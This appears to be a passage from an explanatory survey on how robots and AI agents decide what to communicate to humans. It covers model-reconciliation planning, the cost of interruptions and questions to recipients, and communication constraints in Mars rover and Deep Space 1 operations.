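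The door plan needs only one message because the commander can see the door open. This is an *epistemic side effect*, a change in the human's beliefs that comes from watching a task action. In the robot's original model, the action opens the door if it is unlocked. The rewritten version adds that the human then believes the door is open and was unlocked. MEGA cannot represent such side effects. Without this one, the robot would also have to explain the lock, and the door plan would cost 100 + 2c, which is always 20 more than the best route.

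However, the planner evaluates the plan by what the commander believes at the end of it. Until the robot opens the door, the commander still thinks it's locked and may wonder why the robot is driving up to it. The optimality test doesn't penalize the plan for this temporary confusion.

Here the penalty for sending a message is part of the planning problem, so the planner must search again whenever that penalty changes. MEGA, the older method, would not need a new search. That is an advantage for a robot whose radio link keeps changing, at least if MEGA's search finishes.

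### Dropping the last message

So far, the plan to go through the door has had to look optimal to the commander, which is why the robot reports the blocked corridor. Sreedharan and colleagues then replaced this requirement with a penalty for looking suboptimal. With the message cost still at 100, the planner chose the same route but no longer explained anything.

The robot's actions cost 100 either way. Explaining the corridor adds another 100, while staying silent about it adds the penalty, so the robot stays silent whenever the penalty is below 100. If the penalty is simply the extra cost that the commander sees, it must be below 100, because the whole route costs only 100 and the route the commander prefers costs more than zero. With these costs, the exponential penalty in the textbook by Sreedharan and colleagues would reverse the result. All the costs on this map are multiples of 10,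 so the smallest excess the commander could see is 10, and the exponential of 10 is about 22,000, far more than the 100 that explaining adds, so the robot would explain the corridor.

In the textbook's version of the method, the planner adds the penalty to the cost of the plan's last action. At that point, the plan includes all the robot's actions and explanations, so the planner can compare it with the best plan in the corrected mental model.

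Even with a penalty, the robot can't take its best route silently, because the commander believes that fire has blocked the passage from P2 to P3. The rewritten problem allows a move only if the commander thinks it's possible.

### When messages are cheap enough

The textbook's rule for low-cost messages comes from *Expectation-Aware Planning*, where Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the robot keeps its best plan if the total cost of all possible messages is no more than the difference in cost between that plan and the next best one. The rule assumes that the plan must look optimal after the explanation. The planner then pairs the plan with its minimally complete explanation, and if several plans tie for best, it chooses the one with the lowest-cost explanation.

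The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the planner chose a worse plan. Switching to the robot's best plan would save at least the difference between the two cheapest plans, and explaining it would cost no more than sending every message there is. The switch would therefore pay for itself. (Strictly, the sum of the prices should be below the difference. If the two are equal, a worse plan that needs no messages could tie with a best plan that needs all of them.)

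The rescue map has three possible corrections, and any two plans with different costs differ by at least 10. The robot is therefore guaranteed to keep its best route if each message costs less than about 3.3, and in the example each costs 1. The guarantee is cautious, since the robot actually keeps that route until the cost per message reaches 20, but it's useful because a designer can apply it without first finding the alternatives.

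Sreedharan and colleagues prove the guarantee only for what they call the canonical version of the rewritten problem, which has a message for every possible correction and no task actions that also change the human's beliefs. Opening the door does change those beliefs, so a problem that includes it isn't canonical. An action like that can reveal a fact the explanation didn't need, so the human may learn more than the shortest explanation contains.

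### How hard the problem is

Sreedharan and colleagues also prove that finding a valid solution to an expectation-aware planning problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable amount of time. Ordinary planning is PSPACE-complete too, so by this measure taking the human into account makes the problem no harder.

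The result is not very surprising, because a valid solution only has to work both for the robot and in the corrected mental model. The robot can always report every difference between the two models, which makes them identical, so any plan that works for the robot is then valid. The theorem doesn't cover the difficult part, which is deciding which facts to leave out.

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, studied that part for a plan the robot has already chosen. They showed that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is complete for the class $\Sigma^p_2$. Problems in this class ask whether some choice works against every possible reply. Here the choice is a set of facts to explain, and it fails if the corrected mental model allows a lower-cost plan than the robot's. Computer scientists believe $\Sigma^p_2$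 is easier than PSPACE, but that doesn't make explaining easier than planning, because the question assumes the robot already has a plan. Neither theorem directly covers choosing a plan and an explanation together at the lowest total cost.

### Which method is faster?

Sreedharan and colleagues compared their method with the approximate version of MEGA on five standard sets of planning problems. Each set had fifteen problems, with ten random model changes in three of the sets and five in the other two, Gripper and Driverlog. A message cost twice as much as an ordinary action, and the robot had to give all its explanations before it started work.

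| Problem set | Solved by the new method | Solved by model-space search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Elevator | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Gripper | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Satellite | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The new method solved 39 of the 75 problems, and model-space search solved 22. Most of the difference comes from the Elevator problems. Both methods solved the same number of Blocksworld problems, but the new method took 569 seconds on average, compared with 2,319 for model-space search. The costs of its solutions were no higher than those of MEGA-approx, which can miss the lowest-cost solution.

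The average times don't match the stated time limit. Sreedharan and colleagues say they stopped any run that reached 30 minutes and counted it as 1,800 seconds, yet model-space search averages 3,600 seconds on Satellite, where it solved nothing. The averages would make sense if the limit had been an hour. The counts of solved problems are a better guide, and by that measure neither method is dependable, since even the new one failed on nearly half of these problems.

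Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the new method's speed to planning heuristics, which are estimates of how far a partial plan is from the goal. Because the method treats messages as actions, these estimates can also guide the choice of messages. They suggest that Gripper was an exception because it had so few model differences, but Driverlog had just as few, and the new method was still faster there.

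A more recent comparison is more favourable to simple search. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) report in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most programs that find explanations still search the corrected models blindly, trying the shortest explanations first. They tried turning the task into a two-player game. The leader picks the facts to explain and then carries out the robot's plan. The follower tries to find a shorter plan in the corrected model, or to show that the robot's plan fails there. If the follower can do neither, the explanation is good.

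Sreedharan and Bercher tested this on 20 problems, each in five versions with five random changes to the starting facts. The game-based method and blind search both solved all 100 versions. Blind search averaged 2 to 50 seconds, depending on the problem, and was faster than the game-based method on half of the problems. The game-based method took from a fraction of a second to more than five minutes. Another new method, which used actions with several possible outcomes to stand for all the shorter plans, solved only 18 of the 100 versions.

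Sreedharan and Bercher think that blind search did well because the shortest explanations averaged only 1 to 3.6 facts. With five differences, there are also only 32 corrected models to check. On the Blocksworld problems, where explanations tended to be longest, the game-based method was faster every time. All the programs in this comparison explain a plan that the robot has already chosen, so none of them could have weighed the detour through the door against sending a message.

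## What a message costs the person who receives it

MEGA assigns the same communication cost to every fact, but two messages that each contain one fact can place very different burdens on the commander who receives them. The commander has to interrupt another task, read the message, work out why it matters and then return to that task. A commander who receives a great many messages may stop reading them.

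### Acting, asking or waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research (1999), describes an early attempt to account for interruption in an agent's decisions. A program called LookOut scanned each email a person opened and estimated how likely they were to want to put an appointment in their calendar. It could then create the appointment, ask whether they wanted one, or do nothing.

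Each option has one value if the person wants the appointment and another if they don't. If $p$ is the probability that they want it, the expected utility of acting is

$$p \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, unwanted}),$$

and the other two options work the same way. The program picks whichever comes out highest. Here are some invented values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Person wants an appointment | Person doesn't |
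|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when

$$0.8p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.3p + (1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.375.$$

A similar sum puts the switch from asking to acting at about 0.78. Between those two probabilities the program should ask.

Horvitz points out that the values depend on the person's attention, and that an unwanted action does more harm when the person is concentrating on another task. The same is presumably true of an unwanted question. Suppose concentration lowers the value of an unwanted question from 0.7 to 0.2 and the rest of the table stays the same. Asking is then never the best option. The program should create the appointment if $p$ is above 0.59 and otherwise do nothing. At a probability of 0.7, it would now create the appointment, where previously it would have asked first. Giving more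 weight to the harm of interruption can therefore make an agent act more often as well as ask less.

Horvitz also measured how long people spent on an email before they turned to their calendar. The time rose with the email's length along an S-shaped curve, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. Even reading time, the easiest part of the burden on the recipient to measure, varies from message to message.

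### What interruption does to other work

Mark (2005) notes that after an interruption people have to reorient themselves to what they were doing, and that one interruption can come during another. Lost minutes would be a natural measure of this disruption, since planners often measure action costs in minutes too.

Lost time may be a poor measure of the burden a message puts on its recipient. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seemed to make up for the interruptions by working faster, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. A planner that counted only the recipient's lost minutes would treat interruptions as harmless or even slightly beneficial.

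Marsh (2010) reported nearly the reverse in a working paper titled *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress, Pressure or Flow*. So it isn't settled whether interruptions slow people down or strain them, and the answer may depend on the work. A designer who measures only one of these effects could easily miss the harm.

### Communication overhead in human teams

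People who study teams call the time and mental effort spent exchanging information *communication overhead*. *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu et al., 2016) studied 13 teams of four playing a computer game. Each player steered a robot through rooms to collect coloured blocks, could see only the blocks in the robot's current room, and could communicate only by choosing messages from menus. Teams sent an average of 1.4 messages per block when they had to collect six blue blocks, and 3.4 when they had to deliver several colours in a fixed order.

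On the more complex tasks, the five fastest teams volunteered information at a higher rate than the five slowest and sent more messages per request. On the easiest task, the slowest teams sent more status updates, such as "I am in Room A1". On the hardest, the fastest teams sent more messages about the blocks the team needed next, though that result (p = 0.039) missed the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.017. The comparison involves only ten teams, and nobody told them how to communicate, so the faster ones may simply have been better at the game.

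Larger reviews also suggest that counting messages is a poor guide. Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues (2018), in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, pooled earlier studies and found that the quality of a team's communication was more strongly related to its performance than the frequency was. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications*, the effect of quality appeared in teams whose members worked face to face or already knew each other, and not in virtual or unfamiliar teams. A commander outside a building and a robot inside it look more like a virtual team.

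Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues (1998), in *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance*, found that how much management teams communicated helped to predict how overloaded they were, but overload did not predict whether they succeeded. As in the interruption study by Mark and colleagues, the burden on people didn't show up in the results of their work.

### A crash cart that talks

*Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot's messages on teams with little time to spare. The robot was a crash cart, the set of drawers on wheels that holds drugs and equipment for medical emergencies. Teams of three or four treated a manikin in a mock hospital room in five-minute rounds while a monitor beeped loudly. A researcher standing behind the cart controlled its speech and the flashing lights around its drawers.

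The main study had 84 participants, and every team worked under three conditions.

| Cart | Where to find supplies | Reminder to give medication |
|---|---|---|
| Lights for supplies | flashing drawer | speech |
| Speech for supplies | speech | all drawers flash |
| Silent | none | none |

After each round, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. They also rated the cart's usefulness and ease of use. Both communicating carts did better than the silent one on all three measures, and the cart that used speech for supplies did best. Since the other communicating cart swapped speech and flashing between the two kinds of message, the ratings don't show how much of this advantage came from the spoken directions and how much from the flashing reminders.

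In a pilot study with 19 people, some of the cart's messages got in the way. When it said "Kindly open drawer 1", participants rummaged through the drawers while they waited for it to finish. They also couldn't tell what its alert sounds meant. For the main study, Tanjim and colleagues shortened the phrase to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers so that nobody had to count them. A planner that measures a message's cost by the number of facts it contains would assign the same cost to both phrases.

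The study provides better evidence that messages can be useful than of how much they burden the people who receive them. It relies on participants' own ratings and reports no times or error rates, and people with the silent cart had to find everything themselves. The researcher controlling the cart could follow the team's conversation and send only what the team needed. No team used a cart that sent too many messages. The statistical analysis also treats the 84 participants as independent, although teammates shared the same rounds, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 84 independent participants would provide.

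Tanjim and colleagues warn that a speaking robot could add to alarm fatigue, in which staff hear so many alarms that they start to ignore them, but they didn't test for it. Alarm fatigue would be a problem for a planner that penalizes each message separately, because each message would also make the commander less likely to take in the next one. Suppose a commander absorbs 95% of messages at ten an hour and 60% at forty an hour. If only ten of the forty matter, the other thirty make the commander miss three to four more important facts every hour. The planner's estimate of the commander's mental model would also be wrong.

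### Putting a price on a question

A more detailed price comes from research on language-model agents that handle customer service. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, studied the questions these agents ask their users. (This is a different Zhang from the one who introduced explicable plans.)

Questions and explanations both use the human's attention, so the same way of measuring that attention might work for both. But a good question gets the agent information that helps it do its task better, whereas an explanation usually leaves the task as it was and improves what the human knows. The reward figures below cover only questions.

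Zhang and colleagues define *user-attention cost* as a sum over all the optional questions in a conversation:

$$A = \sum_{q} \left[ 1 + \left(1 - \frac{r(q)}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v(q)}{10}\right) \right]$$

The 1 is the base cost of asking any question. The score $r(q)$, from 0 to 20, measures how easy the question is to read and answer, and $v(q)$, from 0 to 10, measures how worthwhile it is to ask. The total cost of a question is therefore between one and three units. The formula leaves out exchanges that the company's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity.

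A separate language model gives both scores. It sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so it judges whether asking made sense at the time. To score highly for value, a question must ask for something that

- isn't already in the conversation;
- the agent can't look up with its tools;
- the task needs; and
- the user is able to supply.

A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. An equally readable question that asks a customer to confirm their only order might have a value of 1, and would cost 2.1 units.

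To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time, leaving out ties. In the other 60 pairs, they thought the conversation with more questions had the more burdensome questions 90.8% of the time, but found it more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time.

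Nearly all of the measure's advantage came from the value score. In the pairs with equal counts, value alone agreed with the annotators 73.6% of the time, compared with about 57% for reading effort alone and for the number of words in the questions. People seem to mind a pointless question more than a long one. If the same holds for explanations, an irrelevant fact would be more tiring than a wordy one, which is a reason not to report every change in a collapsed building. But this evidence comes from two people who read transcripts of conversations with simulated users and didn't have to answer the questions while doing something else. The researchers also chose the equal-count pairs to have a clear gap in cost.

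### How many questions are worth the attention?

Zhang and colleagues then set a limit, which they call an interruption budget, on how many questions an agent could ask. They tested eight language models, including GPT-6-Astra, Grok-4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, on 382 tasks from retail, airline and telecom customer service and from online shopping. Another language model played the customer, starting with a vague request and giving details only when the agent asked. Once an agent reached the limit, it had to continue with the information it had.

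With no limit, the agents averaged 49.4 reward points out of 100. The table compares the budgets with that average. The middle figure in the fourth column is calculated from the others.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Reward points lost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |

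The last column is more informative because agents that ask no questions still earn much of the total reward. A limit on questions can therefore preserve most of the total while removing a large part of what questions contribute. Allowing only one question removes about half of that contribution.

Whether the loss is worth it depends on how much the user minds the questions. Zhang and colleagues write the user's overall benefit as

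$$U = R - \lambda A,$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. It plays the same part as 1/α in MEGA. The *break-even valuation* is the $\lambda$ at which two policies are equally good. If the first policy earns more but demands more attention, it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{A_1 - A_2}.$$

Unlimited asking takes an average of 4.4 units of the user's attention per task. A limit of three questions saves about 1.6 of those units but loses 2.8 points, or about 1.8 points per unit saved. The limit is better for users who would give up more than that to save a unit of attention.

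The same calculation for each smaller budget gives rough thresholds. Below about 1.8 points per unit, the agent should ask freely. From there to about 3.3 points, a budget of two questions is best, and above that, one. A budget of three is best only in a very narrow range, because a budget of two becomes worthwhile at almost the same threshold. Above some level between five and six points, the user would do better with an agent that never asks. These are averages over very different models, so no single agent will match them closely.

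Models differ widely in how much they gain by asking questions. When they could ask without limit, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than seven points for each unit of attention they used, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues deducted three points per unit of attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. A model that gains little from its questions should be allowed fewer of them, even though it may have more to find out.

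Telling the agents to ask sparingly saved only 16% of the cost. The firm budgets saved 73%, 52% and 36%, but those figures leave out required exchanges, such as identity checks, which the customer also has to deal with. Each conversation contained more than three of these. If each one costs a unit, the savings fall to 38%, 27% and 17%.

Budgets also did less well on a research task, where the user had two to twenty clues the agent needed. Limits of one to eight questions saved only 15.6% of the attention cost on average and lost 3.1 points, which wasn't worth it when each unit of attention cost counted as three points. A fixed limit suits tasks with one or two things to find out, but in a collapsed building the number of facts worth communicating may change by the hour.

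### Checking questions against memory

A budget limits how many questions the agent asks but doesn't help it choose which ones to ask. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a review step. Before the agent sends a question, the same language model checks it against a record of the user's earlier answers, a summary of the task so far and recent evidence from its tools. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the answer is already available.

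With the same budgets, the review cut the amount of attention used by a further 12.7%, mostly because the agents asked fewer questions. Average reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. The review removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less and only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. There was no detectable difference in reward between agents with the review and agents without it that used the same amount of attention.

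Without the memory, the review blocked good and bad questions at similar rates, and reward fell slightly at equal cost. One telecom test with GPT-6-Astra shows why. When the agent had no lasting record of the customer's answers, 36% of its questions about phone lines were repeats. Letting the review see more of the recent conversation cut this to 18%, and keeping the customer's exact words cut it to 1%.

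The improvement in question value is less certain than the saving in attention. On a sample of 1,989 questions, the gain was 3.5 points out of 100 when scored by the main judging model and 0.7 when scored by a second model from another company. The smaller gain could be chance, but the second model also agreed less well with the human annotators.

In the shopping tasks, the review mistook the options on a product page for the customer's preferences. If the page listed the available waist sizes, for example, the review might block a question about which size the customer wanted. Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that the review had to give a specific reason for each block, and reward in those tasks rose by 5.2 points in tests with three models. The change seemed to make things worse in retail, so they didn't apply it there.

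A robot that explains needs to remember what it has already told the commander. If the robot knows that the corridor is blocked and the fact is in the shared log, it may wrongly conclude that the commander knows too.

### Choosing what to tell first

Another way to reduce the listener's effort is to communicate only the few most informative facts. Persiani and Hellström (2025) did this for a robot that describes its plan, in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*. Such robots usually list their actions from first to last. Much of that list is useless to someone who wants to know what the robot is trying to do, because many different jobs begin with driving down the same corridor.

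Their robot has a model of which goals and starting facts the user considers possible, and how likely each one is. If $o$ is a description of some of its actions and $\pi_R$ is its plan, the robot looks for the description that maximises

$$\log P(o \mid \pi_R) - \log \mathbb{E}\left[P(o \mid \pi)\right],$$

where the second term averages over all the plans the user thinks possible. Suppose the user thinks four goals equally likely, each with one plan. Mentioning an action that all four plans share gains nothing. Mentioning an action that only the robot's own plan contains settles the matter, and is worth two bits of information.

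Persiani and Hellström tested this on ten people, using pictures of a simulated warehouse where a robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. The participants saw the robot's plan one sentence at a time and tried to identify its goal. In one example, the account in plan order took four sentences to reach the first object, while the informative version began with the two objects and the exit.

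Participants who saw the informative version were right 85% of the time after an average of two sentences, or a fifth of the plan. Those who saw the plan in reverse order needed about half of it to do as well, and those who saw it in the normal order needed almost all of it.

Identifying a goal is easier than accepting a route, though. The participants could see the whole layout and had three goals to choose from. The rescue commander already knows the goal but has the wrong map, and a list of the robot's actions may not correct it. The most informative description of a plan can therefore fail to explain it fully.

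### Spreading facts out, or waiting for a question

A robot can also break an explanation into parts. Persiani and Hellström mention earlier work by Zakershahrak and colleagues, *Order Matters*, whose method reorders an explanation to suit the user's cognitive load. Smaller parts should be easier to absorb, but each one is another interruption, and the commander has only a partial explanation until the last part arrives.

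If the robot has to report both the rubble and the fallen wall before it goes through the gap, the commander will be less puzzled if it reports the wall first, because the route then looks slow rather than impossible. Reporting the rubble first is better if the commander might send someone down the corridor before the second message. A planner that checks the commander's mental model only after the last message rates both orders the same.

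Explaining only on request may reduce the burden on listeners further, since they choose the moment and the subject, but they have to suspect that something is missing before they ask. A commander who believes that the corridor is clear has no reason to ask about it. Persiani and Hellström cite a kitchen robot that lets users say which parts of its task interest them before it describes those parts. The fast teams that Butchibabu and colleagues studied sent more information per request than the slow ones, which is another reason for caution about explaining only on request. If people have to ask for everything, the robot sends fewer messages, but people have the added effort of asking.

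LookOut had a setting between interrupting the user and staying silent. The program did nothing until the user clicked on its icon, but it could put a red check mark there when it would otherwise have stepped in. Pointing at the icon brought up a summary of the action it would have taken. A rescue robot could similarly mark its new route on the commander's map and give the reasons if the commander selects it. The robot would still need to send a message about the blocked corridor if someone else might be about to use it.

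## When the link is slow, narrow or missing

A commander needs a working link to the robot to select a marked route and read the reasons for it. In the earlier preprint on MEGA, Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a rover on Mars or a robot in a collapsed building may have so little bandwidth that it should prefer explicable plans. That sounds reasonable, but a bad link can mean a long delay, a low data rate, contact only at set times or no contact at all, and each changes the cost of explaining differently.

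### Delay and data rate

Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second. Seawater absorbs them quickly, so underwater vehicles mostly use sound, which travels at only about 1.5 kilometres per second.

| Who is communicating | Distance | One way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Mars, near their closest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Earth and Mars, further apart | 235 million km | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
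| Earth and Mars, near their furthest | 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Ship and underwater vehicle | 3 km | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Commander and robot in a building | 300 m | a millionth of a second | two millionths of a second |

The times are calculated from the distances. The time for 235 million kilometres agrees with a Deep Space 1 mission log published by SpaceDaily, in which a signal's round trip to the probe at that distance took just over 26 minutes.

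Delay slows conversation, because every question about an explanation adds another round trip. But a robot can still send an explanation and carry on just as easily. The team's view of the robot is equally delayed, so if a rover sends a picture of an odd turn together with the reason for it, the team gets both at once.

Each fact takes longer to send at a low data rate, which raises the communication cost that MEGA counts, but facts are small. Suppose an underwater vehicle's acoustic modem carries 1,000 bits per second. A fifty-character message takes 0.4 seconds to send, while a one-megabyte photograph takes more than two hours. If the ship and the vehicle share a numbered list of 1,000 likely model differences, ten bits are enough to identify one of them.

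A mission can also send a little data immediately and the rest later. When Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter relayed its landing data in real time, according to NASA. Another orbiter, MAVEN, recorded all the radio frequencies around the rover's signal, and the recording took several hours to reach Earth.

### Contact at set times, or not at all

The rovers rely on orbiters to relay most of their data, so they must wait for one to pass overhead. Scientific American reports that Europe's Trace Gas Orbiter handled most of this traffic, with MAVEN second. NASA lost contact with MAVEN on 6 December 2025 and declared its mission over in June 2026. According to Space.com's *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*, MAVEN supported just over 8% of relay sessions over its lifetime but returned nearly 18% of the science data from the surface, so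 the number of sessions is a poor guide to how much data a rover can send.

NASASpaceflight's *NASA loses contact with MAVEN, Perseverance continues roving around Jezero* (2025) reported that the Perseverance and Curiosity teams had to change their plans to suit the remaining orbiters. A NASA official later said the changes shouldn't affect the rovers' scientific output, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

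Communication with Mars also becomes unreliable for a few weeks roughly every two years, when the planet passes behind the Sun. The latest such solar conjunction lasted from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to Scientific American. Teams know the dates years ahead, so they can leave their rovers with suitable work.

Nobody could prepare for MAVEN's silence in that way. CBS News reports that engineers later found fragments of signal in recordings from NASA's antennas, which showed that the spacecraft was rotating 2.7 times a minute. They learned this too late to help the spacecraft.

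Robots underground or in a collapsed building can lose contact by driving out of range. *Heterogeneous Team Coordination on Partially Observable Graphs with Realistic Communication* (Zhou, Limbu and colleagues, 2024) models a team of robots that explore alone and share what they know when they meet. Each robot regularly broadcasts a greeting. If another robot answers and the first confirms, they merge their maps. Each must be able to reach the other, so the weaker radio sets the range, though robots in between can relay messages.

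In this model the robots share everything they have mapped. The cost of each exchange is fixed and very small, and no human has to understand the result. Zhou and colleagues leave more realistic communication costs to future work.

A fixed cost for each contact leads to different choices from a cost for each fact, and MEGA would miss the difference. Suppose the robot in the invented building finds both the rubble and the fallen wall, but has to drive six minutes back to the lobby to report them. The trip takes the same time whether it reports one fact or two, so once there, it has no reason to choose the slower stairwell just to avoid reporting the second.

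### What a reply costs on Mars

Suppose a rover 235 million kilometres away finds soft sand on the route its team expects it to take. It stops, intending to send a one-line explanation and wait for a reply. This example uses an invented schedule and assumes that an orbiter relays messages immediately.

| Event | Local time at the rover |
|---|---|
| Rover finds the sand and stops | 12:00 |
| Orbiter passes and relays the explanation | 15:00 |
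| Explanation reaches Earth | 15:13 |
| Team has agreed on a reply | 16:13 |
| Reply reaches the rover at the next opportunity | 09:00 the next day |

The rover has waited about 21 hours, and the signals were travelling for only 26 minutes of that, about 2%. A faster radio would hardly help, but another orbiter pass in the evening might avoid most of the overnight wait.

If the rover could have driven for three more hours that afternoon at 60 metres an hour, it lost 180 metres by waiting. Perseverance covered about 40 kilometres in its first five years or so, according to NASASpaceflight, which works out at a little over 20 metres a day. The lost distance therefore equals about eight days of average progress, though that average includes many days when the rover stayed in place to study rocks.

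Waiting also takes energy. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) explain that Perseverance's generator runs constantly but can't supply enough power to keep the rover's computer awake, even when the rover is doing nothing else, so the battery recharges only while the rover sleeps. Some instruments also need heating before use, which takes longer in the cold, so postponing work to a colder time of day may use more energy.

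The rover could instead drive around the sand at noon and send the same explanation at 15:00. The team would learn the reason just as soon, and the rover would not lose an afternoon of driving. Waiting only gives the team a chance to choose something else. That chance could be worth losing 180 metres of driving if a bad choice might leave the rover stuck for good, but not if the team only wants to know why it turned.

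### Deep Space 1 and its four tones

In the 1990s NASA's spacecraft engineers spent much of their time reading data that showed nothing wrong. The Deep Space Network, whose large antennas communicate with distant probes, also couldn't have served all the missions NASA was planning. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) proposed that a spacecraft should assess its own condition and send a simple tone to show how urgently it needed attention. They first had the idea while trying to fit a mission to Pluto into its budget.

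NASA tried the idea on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, describes the four tones.

| Tone | Frequency setting | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 kHz | No need for engineering data | Everything works as expected |
| Interesting | 25 kHz | Make contact when convenient | A device has reset after a passing error |
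| Important | 30 kHz | Make contact within a certain time | Memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | 35 kHz | Intervene immediately | The mount that steers the engine is stuck |

A tone chosen from four carries only two bits of information. DeCoste and colleagues treat it as a request for people to do something. They warn against thinking of it as a small amount of spacecraft data, because it would then be easy to argue for a little more. The tone shows only whether there is something to explain and how soon someone should find out. It contains no model difference, so it isn't an explanation in the sense used by planning researchers.

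Each tone was a pair of frequencies, one on either side of the spacecraft's normal radio frequency. A detector on the ground searched for all four pairs. Because the spacecraft's frequency drifted, the detector analysed the signal in short slices, corrected them for the drift and added them together, which made a faint tone stand out from the noise. It then picked the strongest of the four tones, if it was above a threshold. The designers wanted to detect very weak tones within 1,000 seconds, using a smaller antenna than receiving full data would need.

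In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues describe a ground system that responded according to the tone it received. It would email someone about a routine event, page them about a pressing one and perhaps telephone them in an emergency. The recipient had to acknowledge the alert. The team could change which events triggered which tone. A device reset might be urgent early in the mission, when nobody expected it, and merely interesting once engineers understood it. The right tone depended on what people already knew as well as on the spacecraft's condition.

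Deep Space 1 particularly needed such a system because its ion engine produced a very gentle thrust over long periods. A serious fault would put the spacecraft into standby and shut the engine down. Sherwood and colleagues explain that the team would eventually receive data only once a week, so it might not notice the shutdown for a week, and that the spacecraft would miss its target asteroid if it lost more than a few weeks of thrust.

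If the tone called for contact, the spacecraft would send a summary with the most important data first. The summary began with an overview of events since the last contact, followed by detailed records of any "episode" in which a reading had gone outside its limits. These records included the preceding minutes and readings from related sensors. Occasional snapshots of all the sensors filled the gaps. The limits varied with the spacecraft's activity, because a temperature that was normal during a turn might be worrying during quiet flight.

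### What the tests found

On 6 January 1999 the ground station detected all four tones in the right order, after the engineers had allowed for a 20-second offset in the spacecraft's clock. Wind stopped the antenna several times during the 3 March test. On 24 March the detector found the tones at the wrong frequencies because nobody had entered a correction for the spacecraft's radio.

In three tests in April, the spacecraft's own software chose the tone, and the engineer at the detector didn't know which one to expect. The detector identified it each time. But all three tests produced the "interesting" tone, so they provide little evidence of how well the software could choose among the four. The team had aimed to detect at least 95% of tones, but DeCoste and colleagues give no overall detection rate, and the dozen test days in their log could hardly have established a rate that high.

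The summaries took longer to get right. The engineers first turned them on in February but turned them off after several hours, because many of the alarm limits were in engineering units while much of the data was in raw numbers. In March, some sensors that could read only from 0 to 255 gave negative values, which exposed an error in the flight software. Improved summaries started in June, with limits set by the spacecraft's engineers.

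That version still produced false alarms. Some came from readings that really had gone outside their limits, but too briefly to show up in the data normally sent to the ground. Others came from turns the spacecraft made to take pictures for navigation, which changed its temperature and power readings. The engineers expected these changes, but the software kept reporting them until the engineers corrected its model by changing the definition of a manoeuvre.

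DeCoste and colleagues say the system was fully validated in July 1999, but the team did not rely on it during the main mission. Earlier that year, Marc Rayman, the deputy mission manager, had told IT World Canada that the team had tested the tones and summaries but "we haven't yet relied on it". The spacecraft had software to send the urgent tone when it went into standby, but the team never enabled it.

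Deep Space 1 did have reason to send that tone. According to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Deep Space 1 Mission Log*, a temporary problem put the spacecraft into standby on 28 July, just over half a day before it was due to meet the asteroid Braille. The operations team quickly returned it to normal.

Nobody had relied on the tones, so there were no actual savings to measure. DeCoste and colleagues instead estimated that, in the extended mission, tones would cut the antenna time needed every four weeks from 48 hours to 18, and its cost from $29,198 to $10,950. More than half of the 30 hours saved would come from cancelling every other long data session, and the team hadn't yet decided whether it could do that. The team went on to use the tones almost every week until May 2000.

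### Perseverance's decisions, explained afterwards

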